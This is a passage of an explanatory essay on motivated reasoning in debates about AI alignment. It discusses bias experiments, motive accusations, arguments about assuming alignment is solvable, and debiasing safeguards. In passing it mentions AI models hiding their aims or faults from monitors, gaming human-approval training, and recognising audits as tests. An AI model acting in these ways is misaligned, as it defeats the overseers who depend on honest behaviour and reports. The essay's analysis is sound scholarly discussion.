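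His participants tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. The design would work for alignment researchers if the questions were about today's models. It wouldn't work for the main question, which is about far more capable systems, because nobody knows the answer, so nobody could write a true message.

### Does arguing make people biased?

In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) varied the order in which people received information. The order shouldn't affect a Bayesian's final beliefs. But information that gives a person a motive can affect how she interprets everything she learns afterward.

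In the first experiment, Americans read reasons for or against real ballot propositions, and learned either before or after the reasons which party's supporters endorsed each proposition. Their own party's endorsement affected their voting plans more than twice as much as a reason in favour did, and they found reasons more persuasive when the reasons fitted their existing views. The endorsement had no more influence when people saw it before the reasons, so the experiment found no sign that it changed how they read them. Many people would call the results motivated reasoning, but the participants may simply have thought that their party tends to support good policies.

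The second experiment left out the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew beforehand, the gap was nearly 12%. If these are percentage points around an even split, knowing their side while reading made the odds ratio between people arguing for and against about 1.2 times as large.

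Little and Nunnari also asked for people's opinions after each piece of information. Those who knew they would argue in favour moved towards "yes" as they read, and this shift explained about half of the order effect. The researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. They found no clear difference in what people remembered.

They suggest, speculatively, that activists and politicians may reason in a more motivated way than ordinary voters do, because they spend so much time arguing. The same could be true of people who debate alignment in public, such as a company spokesman who argues every week that the next model is safe, or a campaigner who argues that it isn't. But the participants were assigned a side, whereas people usually choose to campaign for something they already believe.

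Herd thinks a good fraction of what psychologists call confirmation bias is probably motivated reasoning. He admits there isn't much direct evidence and that his own background in brain research makes him expect this answer. The experiments show that a motive can change beliefs when priors are equal, but they can't show whether it has changed a particular researcher's beliefs, because nobody assigned that researcher's motives and we can't observe what the same person would have believed with different ones.

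### Accusing someone of a motive

People in an argument usually infer a motive from a belief's convenience. Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties affect people's views of risk, warns in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that this inference easily becomes circular. The accuser claims that someone holds a belief because it is useful to her, and the only evidence is that it is useful. Kahan thinks the accuser has to identify a specific mechanism, such as crediting evidence selectively, and plausibly explain how it is operating.

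Even a proven motive doesn't refute a claim. Suppose an engineer with $44 million in shares argues that each generation of AI models can safely supervise the next. Whether she is right depends on things like how much more capable each generation is than the last, and her shares don't affect that. A critic can mention the shares to explain why she missed a flaw in her argument, but he first has to show that the flaw exists.

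Optimists and pessimists can accuse each other of motivated belief just as easily, since each side has several possible motives. With small changes, the same accusations would work equally well in an argument about nuclear war or climate change. Since a possible motive can be found for almost any opinion about almost any danger, finding one doesn't help anyone decide which opinion is right.

### When a motive is evidence

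Motives matter when a listener can't check someone's reasons and has to rely on his judgment. If a bribed mathematician publishes a proof, other mathematicians can check it and ignore the bribe. But if he only says he has seen a proof and found it convincing, the bribe is very relevant.

Suppose an expert's statement that alignment is easy would normally double a listener's odds that it is, but she learns that he would have said "easy" whatever he had found. His statement then has a Bayes factor of 1, so she should return to her earlier odds. She shouldn't go lower, because a worthless endorsement of "easy" isn't evidence for "hard". People who say "of course the company claims its model is safe" sometimes make this mistake and become more afraid than they were before the company spoke. More fear would be justified if the company had a strong incentive to claim that its model was safe but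 said only that it hoped so.

Readers can partly check most statements about alignment. They can follow the six steps of Carlsmith's argument for themselves, but his probability for each step is a judgment. Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance of AI takeover under a reckless policy depends even more on judgment. A reader who knows the field well can check more than a politician who has an afternoon to decide whom to believe, and so has less need to think about motives.

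A motive can also matter when every published fact is true, because it can affect which facts someone publishes. Suppose a model would pass any given audit 80% of the time if alignment is easy and 40% of the time if it's hard. An AI company reports that the model passed three audits. If the company ran only those three, the passes multiply the odds of "easy" by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. But if it ran ten and would have published any three passes it got, the report multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, because a model would very probably pass at least three audits out of ten either way. A reader could check all three audits, find no mistakes, and still be badly misled. The company's motive gives her a reason to ask how many audits it ran.

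### Who bothers to argue

Public arguments about alignment can also be lopsided even when nobody's reasoning is motivated. Someone who concludes that AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to write essays, answer objections and start organisations, while someone unconvinced by the same arguments will usually go back to what she was doing. Some people in the debate call this difference a "motivation gap", though the motive affects whether people speak and needn't affect what they believe.

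Suppose 1,000 equally thoughtful people study the question, and half of them conclude that the danger is great. If 20% of the worried half write a careful essay and 1% of the others do, a newcomer will find 100 careful essays on one side and 5 on the other. Looking for the best essay won't correct this imbalance. If neither side's essays are better on average, there's a 95% chance that a worried author wrote the best one, because worried authors wrote 95% of the essays.

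The few unworried people who write about alignment may not be typical of their side. Many will have an extra reason to write, such as disliking the AI safety movement, fearing regulation or enjoying a fight. Their essays may therefore be angrier or lazier than those the silent majority could have written. A newcomer who reads them may conclude that only cranks and bullies disagree with the pessimists.

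Something similar can happen in alignment research. If researchers always quit when they came to think alignment was easy, as Garriga-Alonso did, those who remained would on average think it was hard, even if the evidence had become more hopeful.

A motivation gap doesn't show that the more motivated side is wrong. The scientists who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer cared far more than most of their doubters, and they were right. The gap can also close or reverse when money is involved. Companies that sell fossil fuels had a strong reason to pay for arguments against action on climate change. AI companies and their investors would have a similar reason to pay for arguments against strict AI regulation if it threatened their profits. A newcomer could then find that most of the polished essays were on the optimistic side.

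Secrecy also affects which arguments get published. Someone who believes an AI could cause a catastrophe may have a specific method in mind but consider it too dangerous to publish, so their public case for a high p(doom) will be vaguer than their private one. An AI company might withhold a promising alignment method because rivals could copy it, or an alarming test result on its lawyers' advice. Readers can't tell from the published arguments which of these omissions matters most.

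This also makes it hard to respond to people who say their best argument is too dangerous to share. They may be telling the truth, and a responsible person might well withhold such an argument. But nobody else can check it, so listeners have to rely on the speaker's judgment and have good reason to ask what the speaker would gain or lose by being right.

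## Should researchers assume that alignment is easy enough to solve?

Researchers who plan as if alignment were solvable can defend this with an argument that sounds like wishful thinking but doesn't have to be:

1. If alignment is too hard to solve in time, AI will kill everyone whatever researchers do.
2. So their work can make a difference only if alignment is easy enough to solve.
3. People should choose their actions for the cases where those actions could make a difference.
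4. So researchers should act as if alignment is easy enough to solve.

Doctors sometimes reason this way. Suppose a patient has either an infection that antibiotics would cure or an incurable cancer, and the tests make cancer 80% likely. His doctor should give him the antibiotics, which could save him if he has the infection and will do little harm if he doesn't. But she shouldn't tell his family that he probably has an infection.

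Step 4 is also only about what to do. A researcher can accept it while believing there is a 20% or a 2% chance that alignment is easy enough to solve, as long as she doesn't raise her estimate to 70% because her work would otherwise feel pointless.

The doctor's decision is unusually simple, though. She knows that nothing would cure the cancer and that the antibiotics are nearly harmless, and she has to make only one such bet. These conditions often don't hold for alignment researchers.

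### Where effort makes a difference

Step 1 is easy to misuse, because "too hard" may only mean too hard for a particular plan. Suppose a company plans to have each AI model help align the next one, and a critic asks what happens if the models learn to hide their faults. The reply "Then we're doomed anyway" might be true of that plan, but governments could still delay more capable models, or someone could find a method that doesn't rely on the models being honest.

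If researchers should ignore the cases where their work can't help, as in step 3, they should also ignore the cases where nobody needs it. John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, uses this reasoning to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. People make most technologies safe by building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He thinks humanity will probably survive if that process works for AI, so anyone who wants to improve humanity's chances should mostly prepare for the cases where that process fails.

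Trial and error fails when people can't see the problem. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on his dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, and customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks companies do something similar when they train a model on human approval, because this rewards the model for mistakes that the human judges overlook. Trial and error can also fail when harm takes too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a test would have had to run for decades to reveal how the lead harmed people.

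So one researcher can conclude that she should assume alignment is easy, and another that he should assume it is hard, from the same principle of working where it matters. An invented example shows what each of them leaves out. Suppose a researcher's work would multiply the odds of human survival by 1.5, however hard alignment is:

| How hard alignment is | Her probability | Survival without her work | Survival with it | Share of her expected benefit |
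|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 95% | 96.6% | 19% |
| In between | 10% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Very hard | 70% | 1% | 1.5% | 21% |

Her work would do by far the most good in the middle case, so she can reasonably plan mainly for it even though she thinks it is only 10% likely. But suppose she thinks about the middle case so much that it starts to feel 60% likely, and her probabilities for the other two cases drift to the figures in the last column. Her overall forecast of survival without her work would then rise from 25% to 49%, although she had learned nothing new about AI.

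Wentworth's advice makes most sense if the middle cases are rare, and nobody knows whether they are. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to his essay, explores one such case by asking whether developers who had a fairly powerful AI more or less under control could carefully improve it, step by step, until it reliably accepted correction. The response treats the idea as worth exploring, but still holds that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would be reckless and would probably fail.

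### Yudkowsky's objections

In an April 2022 post known as "Death With Dignity", Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the argument for assuming success. He thought humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment. He imagined someone with a clever scheme asking whether to act as if it will work, since everyone is dead if it doesn't, and answered that this would be a way of escaping from unpleasant thoughts. He published the post on April Fools' Day and jokingly presented it as MIRI's new strategy, but Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reports hearing him say basically the same things on other days.

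One of Yudkowsky's objections is that people rarely stop at one assumption. Each time they encounter an unwelcome fact, they say they are doomed if it's true, so they may as well suppose it isn't. He says that even if expected value could justify betting everything on one improbable assumption, a person could do so only once.

Suppose a researcher's plan will work only if all of the following are true:

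- AI progress is gradual.
- Models can't hide their aims from the people monitoring them.
- AI systems can do trustworthy alignment research.
- Companies stop when tests go badly.
- Nobody steals the most capable model.

If each of these assumptions has a 30% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. She is planning for that unlikely case, even though no single assumption seems outrageous. If she has come to think of each one as 70% likely, she will put the chance of all five at 17%, about 70 times too high.

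The assumptions may not be independent. For example, gradual progress would give companies more time to notice bad test results. If all five assumptions were always true or false together, the chance of all being true would be 30%. So a researcher can't judge her plan without listing its assumptions and asking how they are related. Yudkowsky complains that people who make such assumptions usually don't keep track of them.

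He also thinks people who plan around a specific lucky break are unlikely to get it. Even if alignment turns out to be easier than experts believe, it could be for many reasons other than the one they planned on. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because some people kept an accurate picture of a bad situation and were ready to use whatever surprise turned up. He has no data on this, since nobody can study a sample of civilisations that survived. But his argument is a reason to prefer work that would be useful after many kinds of good news, such as building a team that can run large experiments, over work that needs one specific surprise.

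His other main objection is that schemes defended this way tend to do harm. Someone who answers every criticism with "otherwise we're all dead" won't learn from it. Their scheme may also take money and staff away from projects that don't need the assumption.

Yudkowsky overstates his case in places. He says that if a scheme in a complicated, untested field seems at first to have a 40% chance of working, its real chance is 0%, but he offers no evidence of how such schemes have turned out. The rule also depends on his belief, which many optimists reject, that alignment will be full of nasty surprises, as rocketry was. It shouldn't persuade anyone who doesn't already share his pessimism.

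Researchers also cannot avoid unproven assumptions altogether. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* (2026) describes the large AI companies' default plan as empirical work on current systems. Critics object that this plan assumes lessons from AI weaker than humans will still apply to AI that surpasses humans. The post replies that every technical plan, including the theoretical ones, takes a step in the dark because some of the crucial feedback is missing. It recommends making the steps much smaller.

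*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* is more critical of the plan to use each generation of AI to align the next. It compares the companies to an imaginary NASA that builds its rockets out of wood. This NASA knows of no material that would survive burning rocket fuel, but says it is making good progress because it has moved from maple to oak. The post also tries to write the best defence of the companies' position. That defence concedes that the plan has a good chance of killing everyone, and then appeals to what would happen if the companies didn't follow it.

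A company can sometimes justify building a dangerous AI system because the alternative is worse. If a careful company's system had a 30% chance of killing everyone, and a careless rival would otherwise build one with a 60% chance of killing everyone, the careful company should go ahead. But this depends on how likely the rival is to succeed in building it, and on whether both companies could agree to stop. A company that wants to build the system anyway has a motive to believe that the alternative is very bad.

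### Playing to your outs

Ladish thinks Yudkowsky's strategy is right but finds the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing. He prefers "playing to your outs", which comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is a card that would let a losing player win. Suppose a player has 40 cards left in her deck and will lose on the next turn unless she draws one of two outs. She should play as if she will draw one, because nothing she does will matter if she doesn't. A good player can do this while knowing that her chance is only 5%.

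He warns that this doesn't mean betting on one unlikely, clever scheme. Alignment researchers can't look through a deck to find their outs, so he thinks they may have to spend most of their time searching for them. These could include new alignment strategies, unusually talented people, or policies that would give everyone more time.

Ladish also distinguishes between assuming something because it is comfortable and working on something that has to go right. If survival requires both good monitoring of AI models and an international agreement, a researcher can work on monitoring even if she doubts the agreement will happen. Similarly, a mathematician who spends years trying to prove that P equals NP will probably fail, but success would be an extraordinary achievement. It would be much stranger to sell a product that works only if P equals NP.

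Joe Collman replied in the comments that card players know which cards could still win them the game, but people working on AI don't know their equivalent. Someone who thinks her scheme is the last hope could destroy other chances that she hasn't noticed. Suppose her scheme has a 2% chance of saving everyone, and she believes nothing else can. If humanity actually has a 9% chance of surviving in some way she hasn't thought of, and her scheme would cut that by a third, it would remove 3 percentage points of survival chance to add about 2. She could make the same mistake without claiming that there were no other routes to survival, just by failing to consider whether there were any.

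Other commenters thought that a hundred people all playing to their outs might end up working against one another. One pointed out that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to come up with than one that solves the problem, so a few people misreading the slogan could outweigh those it helped. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but he thought a bigger part of the problem was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. He said a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure were bad for motivation, though this was only one conversation and he was unsure how large the effect was.

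To address the motivation problem, Yudkowsky suggested that people measure their work by how much it adds to the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, since both roughly double the odds. A researcher who judges herself this way has less reason to inflate her forecast, because she can be equally proud of her work whether the forecast is good or terrible.

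The log-odds scale works as a way to stay motivated, but it can lead to bad decisions if people take it literally. Suppose they have to choose between a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival and a coin flip that leads to either a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The coin flip is better because it gives a 0.55% chance on average, but someone maximising the average log odds would choose the guaranteed 0.5%.

### Choosing between two plans

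A simple calculation shows when a wish would change what a researcher does. Plan A adds 5 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival if alignment is easy, and nothing if it is hard. Plan B adds 1 point either way. If p is the probability that alignment is easy, then:

- Plan A is worth 5 × p points.
- Plan B is worth 1 point.

The two plans are equally good when p is 20%. Suppose a researcher's evidence supports 10%. Plan A is then worth half a point, and she should choose plan B. If wanting alignment to be easy raises her estimate to 30%, she will think plan A is worth 1.5 points and choose it instead. This mistake lowers the chance of survival by half a percentage point, which is 40 million lives on average in a world of eight billion people. A pessimist whose evidence supports 30%, but who has persuaded himself that p is 10%, makes the opposite mistake and lowers the chance of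 survival by the same amount.

Moving someone from 10% to 30% takes a strong wish, with a bias factor of about 3.9. The laboratory studies that asked for probabilities mostly found much smaller biases. A bias factor of 1.5 would lead the researcher to choose plan A only if her unbiased estimate was already between 14% and 20%, and she'd lose less than 0.3 points by choosing it. So a modest wish mostly affects decisions that were already close, though small biases can build up over a long argument.

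In this example, false hope would have to make the researcher work much harder to be worthwhile. If her evidence supports 10%, she'd have to work twice as effectively on plan A just to do as much good as she would have done with plan B.

She could also have good reason to choose plan A without changing her forecast. If the plan added 15 points when alignment was easy, it would be worth 1.5 points at her honest forecast of 10%. The argument for assuming success is correct in this case, because the benefit is large enough to justify a bet that will probably fail.

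The calculation changes if plan A can do damage. Suppose it still adds 5 points if alignment is easy but removes 1 point if alignment is hard, perhaps because it speeds up AI development. At a 10% chance that alignment is easy, plan A is now worth 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 points, which is worse than doing nothing. The researcher would prefer it to plan B only if she thought the chance was above 33%. Someone who says "if it's hard, we're dead anyway" would leave out this damage, even though the damage is why the researcher's estimate matters so much.

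Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, makes a similar comparison to defend working on the hard version of alignment. By this Leake means stopping powerful AI agents from pursuing goals that people don't care about and from destroying everything of value on the way. Leake multiplies the probability that alignment is hard by what the work could achieve in that case, does the same for easy alignment, and compares the results. Leake thinks the hard case is likely enough, and the plan for it seems workable enough, to justify continuing with that plan.

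This is a direct challenge to step 1, because a problem can be hard without being hopeless. But a wish can also inflate a person's estimate of what her plan would achieve. Suppose plan B really adds only 0.2 points, and its inventor thinks it adds 1 because she has given it ten years of her life. She could be completely realistic about how hard alignment is and still turn down plan A, which is worth 0.5 points at her honest 10%. (A whole field wouldn't have to choose, since it could spread its work across several levels of difficulty.)

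### An exercise with puzzles

In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Raymond Arnold (2024) describes watching people go from "this has to be true" to "this is probably true" in a few minutes. He was testing a planning workshop that used the puzzle game Baba Is You. Players normally learn how a level works by moving things around, but Arnold told them to write a complete plan first, with a probability for each step, and try to solve the level on their first attempt.

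Three junior alignment researchers did this in separate sessions. Each studied a difficult level and said it looked basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. Each then gave that assumption a probability of about 70%, and all three failed. They chose new assumptions that they wouldn't normally have thought likely, gave those about 70% as well, and failed again. By the end, all nine of their predictions had been wrong. The only sign of learning was that one researcher lowered their probability to 60%.

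If their probabilities had been right and the attempts independent, they would have failed all nine in only about one in 40,000 exercises, so they were clearly overconfident. Their assumptions need not have been absurd, though, since nine independent assumptions that each had a 20% chance of being true would all turn out false 13% of the time.

Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and got similar results. Arnold later tried it on a mix of younger and more experienced AI safety people, several of whom leaned towards pessimism, and thought they did better overall. One found the right plan on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability of success. A third, whom he calls Bob, made three attempts and gave each about a 50% chance of success. Bob had expected to be surprised, but still made mistakes of kinds Bob hadn't considered,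 and was left unsure whether long-term planning works at all.

This is weak evidence about alignment researchers in general. The exercise was informal and very small, and it had no control group. The later group differed from the first in both experience and outlook, so nobody can tell whether pessimism helped. The first three participants wanted to solve their levels, but Arnold didn't ask anyone without that stake to judge the same assumptions, so he couldn't tell wishful thinking from ordinary overconfidence. He was also developing a workshop for people who plan badly, which gave him a reason to notice bad planning.

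Arnold notes that a puzzle, unlike a research problem, is designed to be solvable but counterintuitive, and the player gets clear feedback at the end. He thinks puzzles are still mostly easier than real scientific problems. He also found that feeling he was making progress could mislead him. He once spent a long time on a physics problem, trying several approaches and checking for things he had missed, and got it wrong, while his study partner got it right using thought experiments. An alignment researcher who sees steady results on current models could likewise become more confident in the assumption behind her work, even if the results aren't evidence for it.

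One reader of Arnold's post objected that his players had a better excuse than alignment researchers would, because the players knew the level had a solution. If a level is solvable, and it can't be solved unless a certain assumption is true, then the assumption is true. That reasoning is valid, but the players wrongly thought they had ruled out every other solution when they had barely looked for any.

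Suppose a player gives an assumption a 10% chance of being true before she starts to search, and the level has exactly one solution. She looks for a solution that doesn't need the assumption and can't find one. If she searches thoroughly enough to miss such a solution only 5% of the time, her failure to find it should multiply her odds by 20, raising her probability to 69%. If she'd miss it half the time, her odds should only double, raising her probability to 18%. The junior researchers answered as a very thorough searcher would.

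Alignment researchers don't have the guarantee that a workable solution exists. Suppose there is a 60% chance that none exists if the assumption is false. Then even the very thorough searcher has learned little by finding no alternative, because she would probably have found none even if the assumption were false. Her probability that the assumption is true should rise from 10% to only about 15%.

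## Which safeguards have been proposed, and do they work?

The junior researchers who repeatedly gave doubtful assumptions a 70% chance of being true had no plan for what to do if they were false. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Arnold says he is more hopeful about researchers who list the assumptions their work depends on and ask what they would do if those turned out to be wrong. This is easy to try. Other proposals are more demanding, such as public bets, outside audits, and rules requiring developers to prove their systems are safe. Most of them are sensible, but the evidence on whether they work comes mainly from people who had little to lose.

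### Planning for the unwelcome answer

In his 2008 essay *Leave a Line of Retreat*, Yudkowsky suggested a way to make a frightening conclusion easier to think about. Before weighing the evidence, a person supposes that the conclusion is true and works out in detail what she would do. His example is someone who might lose her job. Once she has calculated how long her savings would last and looked at the local job market, she can more fairly estimate her chance of being laid off.

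One proposed safeguard is for people to imagine that their belief is wrong and plan what they would do. This targets their wish to be right before it can affect what they read or how they judge it. Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes that today's training methods will be enough to align far more capable systems. She imagines that they won't be, checks which of her shares have vested, finds out what an outside testing organisation would pay her, and decides what she would say to her colleagues. A campaigner who has predicted disaster for fifteen years could do the same by drafting an article in which he admits that alignment was fairly easy.

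Yudkowsky says the technique requires people to admit which ideas scare them, and then accept each one as a premise instead of listing reasons why it can't be true. They can imagine it is true without conceding that it is likely. He says he uses the technique himself, but he offers no experiment to show that it works.

This safeguard probably works better against the fear of losing a job or being embarrassed than against the fear of death. Yudkowsky reassures readers that people cope with terrible things better than they expect. An engineer can get over losing her job, or a campaigner being embarrassed, but nobody can recover from extinction. The engineer can take some comfort in planning how to make extinction less likely, but not in expecting to cope if it happens.

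### Putting the question the other way round

Julia Galef, who wrote *The Scout Mindset*, recommends approaching a question like a scout, who wants to know what is there, and not like a soldier defending a position. Her thought experiments for this include the selective sceptic test, described in Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset* (2022), in which a person asks whether she would find the same kind of evidence convincing if it supported the other side. The double standard test asks whether she would judge the same behaviour differently if the other side did it. For example, when a Democrat commented in 2009 on his party's plan to abolish the filibuster, a way of blocking votes in the US Senate, he imagined George W. Bush using a similar tactic and said he "wouldn't like it one bit".

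Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* lists other safeguards, including a conformity test, in which a person considers whether she would keep her opinion if the people around her didn't share it. Econlib's *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses* describes the outsider test, in which someone deciding whether to quit a project imagines what a stranger would do if he had just landed in her situation.

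The engineer could try these on her claim about today's training methods, which she thinks is 70% likely to be true. Last month she doubled her odds because her company's newest model passed an audit. She now imagines that the model had failed, and realises she would have complained that the scenarios were artificial and that the model probably recognised them as tests. Both complaints apply equally to a pass, so she decides that the audit should have multiplied her odds by only 1.3, which lowers her estimate to 60%.

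Applying the conformity test, she notices that she has never defended the claim to anyone who rejected it, so she asks a pessimistic friend to attack it. For the outsider test, she imagines a stranger taking over her job and asking why she says 60% and not 30%. Her answer is mostly that the last four models caused no serious trouble. She might reasonably stay at 60%, but she now knows that her estimate depends on how closely those four models resemble a much stronger one.

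To check her 60% estimate, she can use what AIPT Comics' *'The Scout Mindset' teaches us how to not fool ourselves* (2021) calls the equivalent bet test. She imagines choosing between a prize if her claim is true and the same prize if she draws a winning ball from a bag in which 60% of the balls win. If she would rather draw from the bag, she is less than 60% confident in her claim.

### Trials of considering the opposite

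The best evidence for the selective sceptic test comes from a much older experiment that used nearly the same question. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested whether people judge evidence more fairly if they think about how it could have come out differently. In the first experiment, as described in the law review article *Improving Lawyers' Judgment*, sixty supporters and sixty opponents of capital punishment read summaries of two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't.

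Lord and colleagues gave a third of their participants no special instructions, and these people held more extreme views after reading mixed evidence. They told another third to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and this group became just as extreme. The rest had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and their views polarised significantly less. The researchers found a similar advantage in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

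So answering a specific question helped, but trying to be fair had no effect. When a doctoral student later repeated the test, the question affected people's views on technology in education, but its effect on their views about capital punishment was small enough to be due to chance.

Other researchers have tried similar prompts on different tasks. The last row of the table comes from *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, and the others from *Improving Lawyers' Judgment* (2015).

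| Who took part | What they had to think about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Students reading a police file on a shooting | Why the person they suspected might be innocent | No more biased than students who hadn't named a suspect |
| MBA students predicting their job offers and salaries | Why their hopes might not come true | Much more accurate predictions |
| 98 MBA students playing the two sides in a lawsuit | The weaknesses in their own case | 4% of pairs failed to settle, against 35% without the prompt |
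| 481 trial lawyers predicting the results of their own cases | Why they might miss their goal | No significant improvement |
| People rating a supplier after seeing a high starting figure | Why the opposite might be true | Ratings about 0.3 standard deviations lower on some measures, unchanged on others |

The two legal studies are the most relevant because both involve people who want one side to win. In the simulated lawsuit, the two sides' predictions of the judge's award differed by more than $20,000 on average without the prompt and by less than $5,000 with it. But the prompt also told the students that earlier players had been biased by about $20,000, so some students may have just adjusted for that figure.

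Practising lawyers, who had real clients and reputations at stake, did not make significantly more accurate predictions after listing reasons they might fail. The researchers suggest that people who are more deeply invested in an outcome may resist the technique more. If so, it would probably help less with people who have spent a decade on alignment. However, the lawyers in the comparison group listed the same kind of reasons after making their predictions, so the study tested only whether listing them beforehand helps.

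The technique backfired when researchers asked people for as many as ten ways things could have turned out differently. People found it hard to think of ten, and may have taken the difficulty as a sign that few alternatives existed. An alignment researcher should probably try to think of only two or three good reasons she might be wrong.

### Using the tests on other people

In some of the studies that *Improving Lawyers' Judgment* describes, considering the opposite made people less optimistic about what others would do but not about what they would do themselves. People also tend to think they are less biased than the average American or classmate, even after reading about this tendency. Readers who have just learned the selective sceptic test may therefore find it much easier to notice when an opponent fails it than when they do.

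One partial remedy is to let opponents choose the questions. A pessimist could ask the engineer which audit result would have lowered her estimate, and she could ask him what good behaviour by a model would raise his. Each would then have to answer a question they might not have thought of or preferred to avoid.

Some training seems to reduce people's bias even when they are on their own. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) note in *Debiasing Decisions* that early attempts to train people out of biases had little success. They tested instructional videos and computer games that gave players practice and personal feedback. According to the abstract, the games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later, while the videos reduced it by at least 19% both times.

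A later experiment, whose abstract is quoted in Bownds (2019), *Training to reduce cognitive biases*, tested whether this kind of training helps when people don't know that anyone is checking. The researchers trained 290 graduate students either before or after they solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the Challenger shuttle. Those who trained first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their first idea. Who trained first depended on the schedule, so keener students might have signed up for earlier sessions. But the effect held when the researchers compared only students who trained the day before the case with those who trained the day after.

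The benefits of some training last longer than two months. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, high school students were taught to avoid seeing causes where there were none, and the training had an effect six months later on a task with different content. But training often doesn't carry over to new kinds of problems. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review by Axt and To (2024), describes a study in which logic training worked only if people learned both the abstract principles and concrete examples. Within a couple of hours, Arnold got good at a game that trains people to give accurate probabilities, but he found that the skill didn't transfer very well to questions he cared about.

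The students in the Challenger exercise had no personal stake in the shuttle, so the exercise didn't test whether training reduces wishful thinking. Even if training worked equally well against wishful thinking, the gain would be modest. If it removed 30% of the effect on a logarithmic scale, a bias factor of 1.5 in the odds would shrink to about 1.33, and a forecast that should be 20% would come out at 25% instead of 27%.

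### Correcting too far

People who know they may be biased can also overcorrect. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that alignment is easy, and an engineer's wish for it to be easy has raised her estimate only slightly, to 22%. She has read that experts exaggerate, so she divides her odds by 1.5. Her new estimate is 16%, which is off by four percentage points instead of two.

Herd accepts that overcorrection is possible but doubts that anyone does it. This is slightly at odds with his warning that *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* might leave habitually modest readers with too little confidence. One commenter complained that people dismiss confidence too quickly, since someone who understands every side's arguments can sometimes see where those arguments go wrong. Herd agreed that this happens, but thinks people claim it much more often than it is true.

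PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* points out that trained students chose the best solution to the Challenger exercise more often, so the training hadn't simply made them distrust their instincts. But this was a single experiment, and the case had a best solution. An alignment researcher often doesn't even know which way she is biased, because she may want to live and also want her gloomy predictions to come true. Dividing her odds by a fixed number to correct for that bias would therefore be a guess. It is safer to ask whether she would have accepted the same audit if it had reached the opposite result, because that question doesn't assume which way she leans.

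### Giving a range, and a view of one's own

Herd recommends giving probabilities as ranges, because "10–30%" reminds listeners of the uncertainty better than "maybe 20%" does. He adds that a range can still leave unclear whether the speaker has studied the question thoroughly and found that nobody could be more precise, or is guessing about something others know well.

Ranges also make it easier to avoid being wrong. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5–80% has said very little, and her friends may remember whichever end they prefer. To choose between two plans, she needs a single number anyway. A range works best with a central estimate and a sentence explaining the spread.

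Herd also describes the habit of stating two estimates, one based on the person's own reading of the evidence and one that also accounts for what others think. This prevents double counting. Suppose Alice's evidence moves her from even odds to 75%, and Bob says 75% only because he trusts her. If Carol counts both, she arrives at 90%. If Bob had said "50% on my own evidence, 75% after listening to Alice", Carol would have stopped at 75%.

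Some experimental evidence supports keeping estimates separate. Herd reports that a 2011 study by Lorenz and colleagues found that people's guesses got worse when they could see each other's. But few people in the alignment debate give both estimates, and nobody can completely undo the influence of colleagues they respect. Herd calls his suggestions speculative. He also recommends being nice, arguing that an irritated opponent has one more motive to reject a good argument.

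### Deciding in advance what would count

People who write down how they will interpret a result before they see it have less room to read it the way they want. In a hiring experiment that Axt and To describe, gender bias disappeared when people committed to their criteria before judging the applicants. Committing to criteria in advance could also work for alignment evidence, though those criteria are much harder to write than hiring criteria.

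Suppose an outside team secretly trains a model to pursue a harmful aim, and a company's auditors try to discover what it is. Before they begin, an optimist says they have an 80% chance of succeeding if alignment is easy and a 40% chance if it is hard. He should then double his odds that alignment is easy if they succeed, and cut those odds to a third if they fail. A pessimist accepts the 80% but says the chance is 70% if alignment is hard. She should therefore raise her odds only slightly if the auditors succeed, and cut them to two-thirds if they fail. The two can argue about whether 40% or 70% is right before either knows which answer would help their side.

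Some psychology journals now accept studies based on their plans, before the researchers have any results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared these studies with ordinary ones in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of those accepted in advance. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for such studies, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, an AI company that promised to publish every audit would remove the suspicion that it reported only the best ones.

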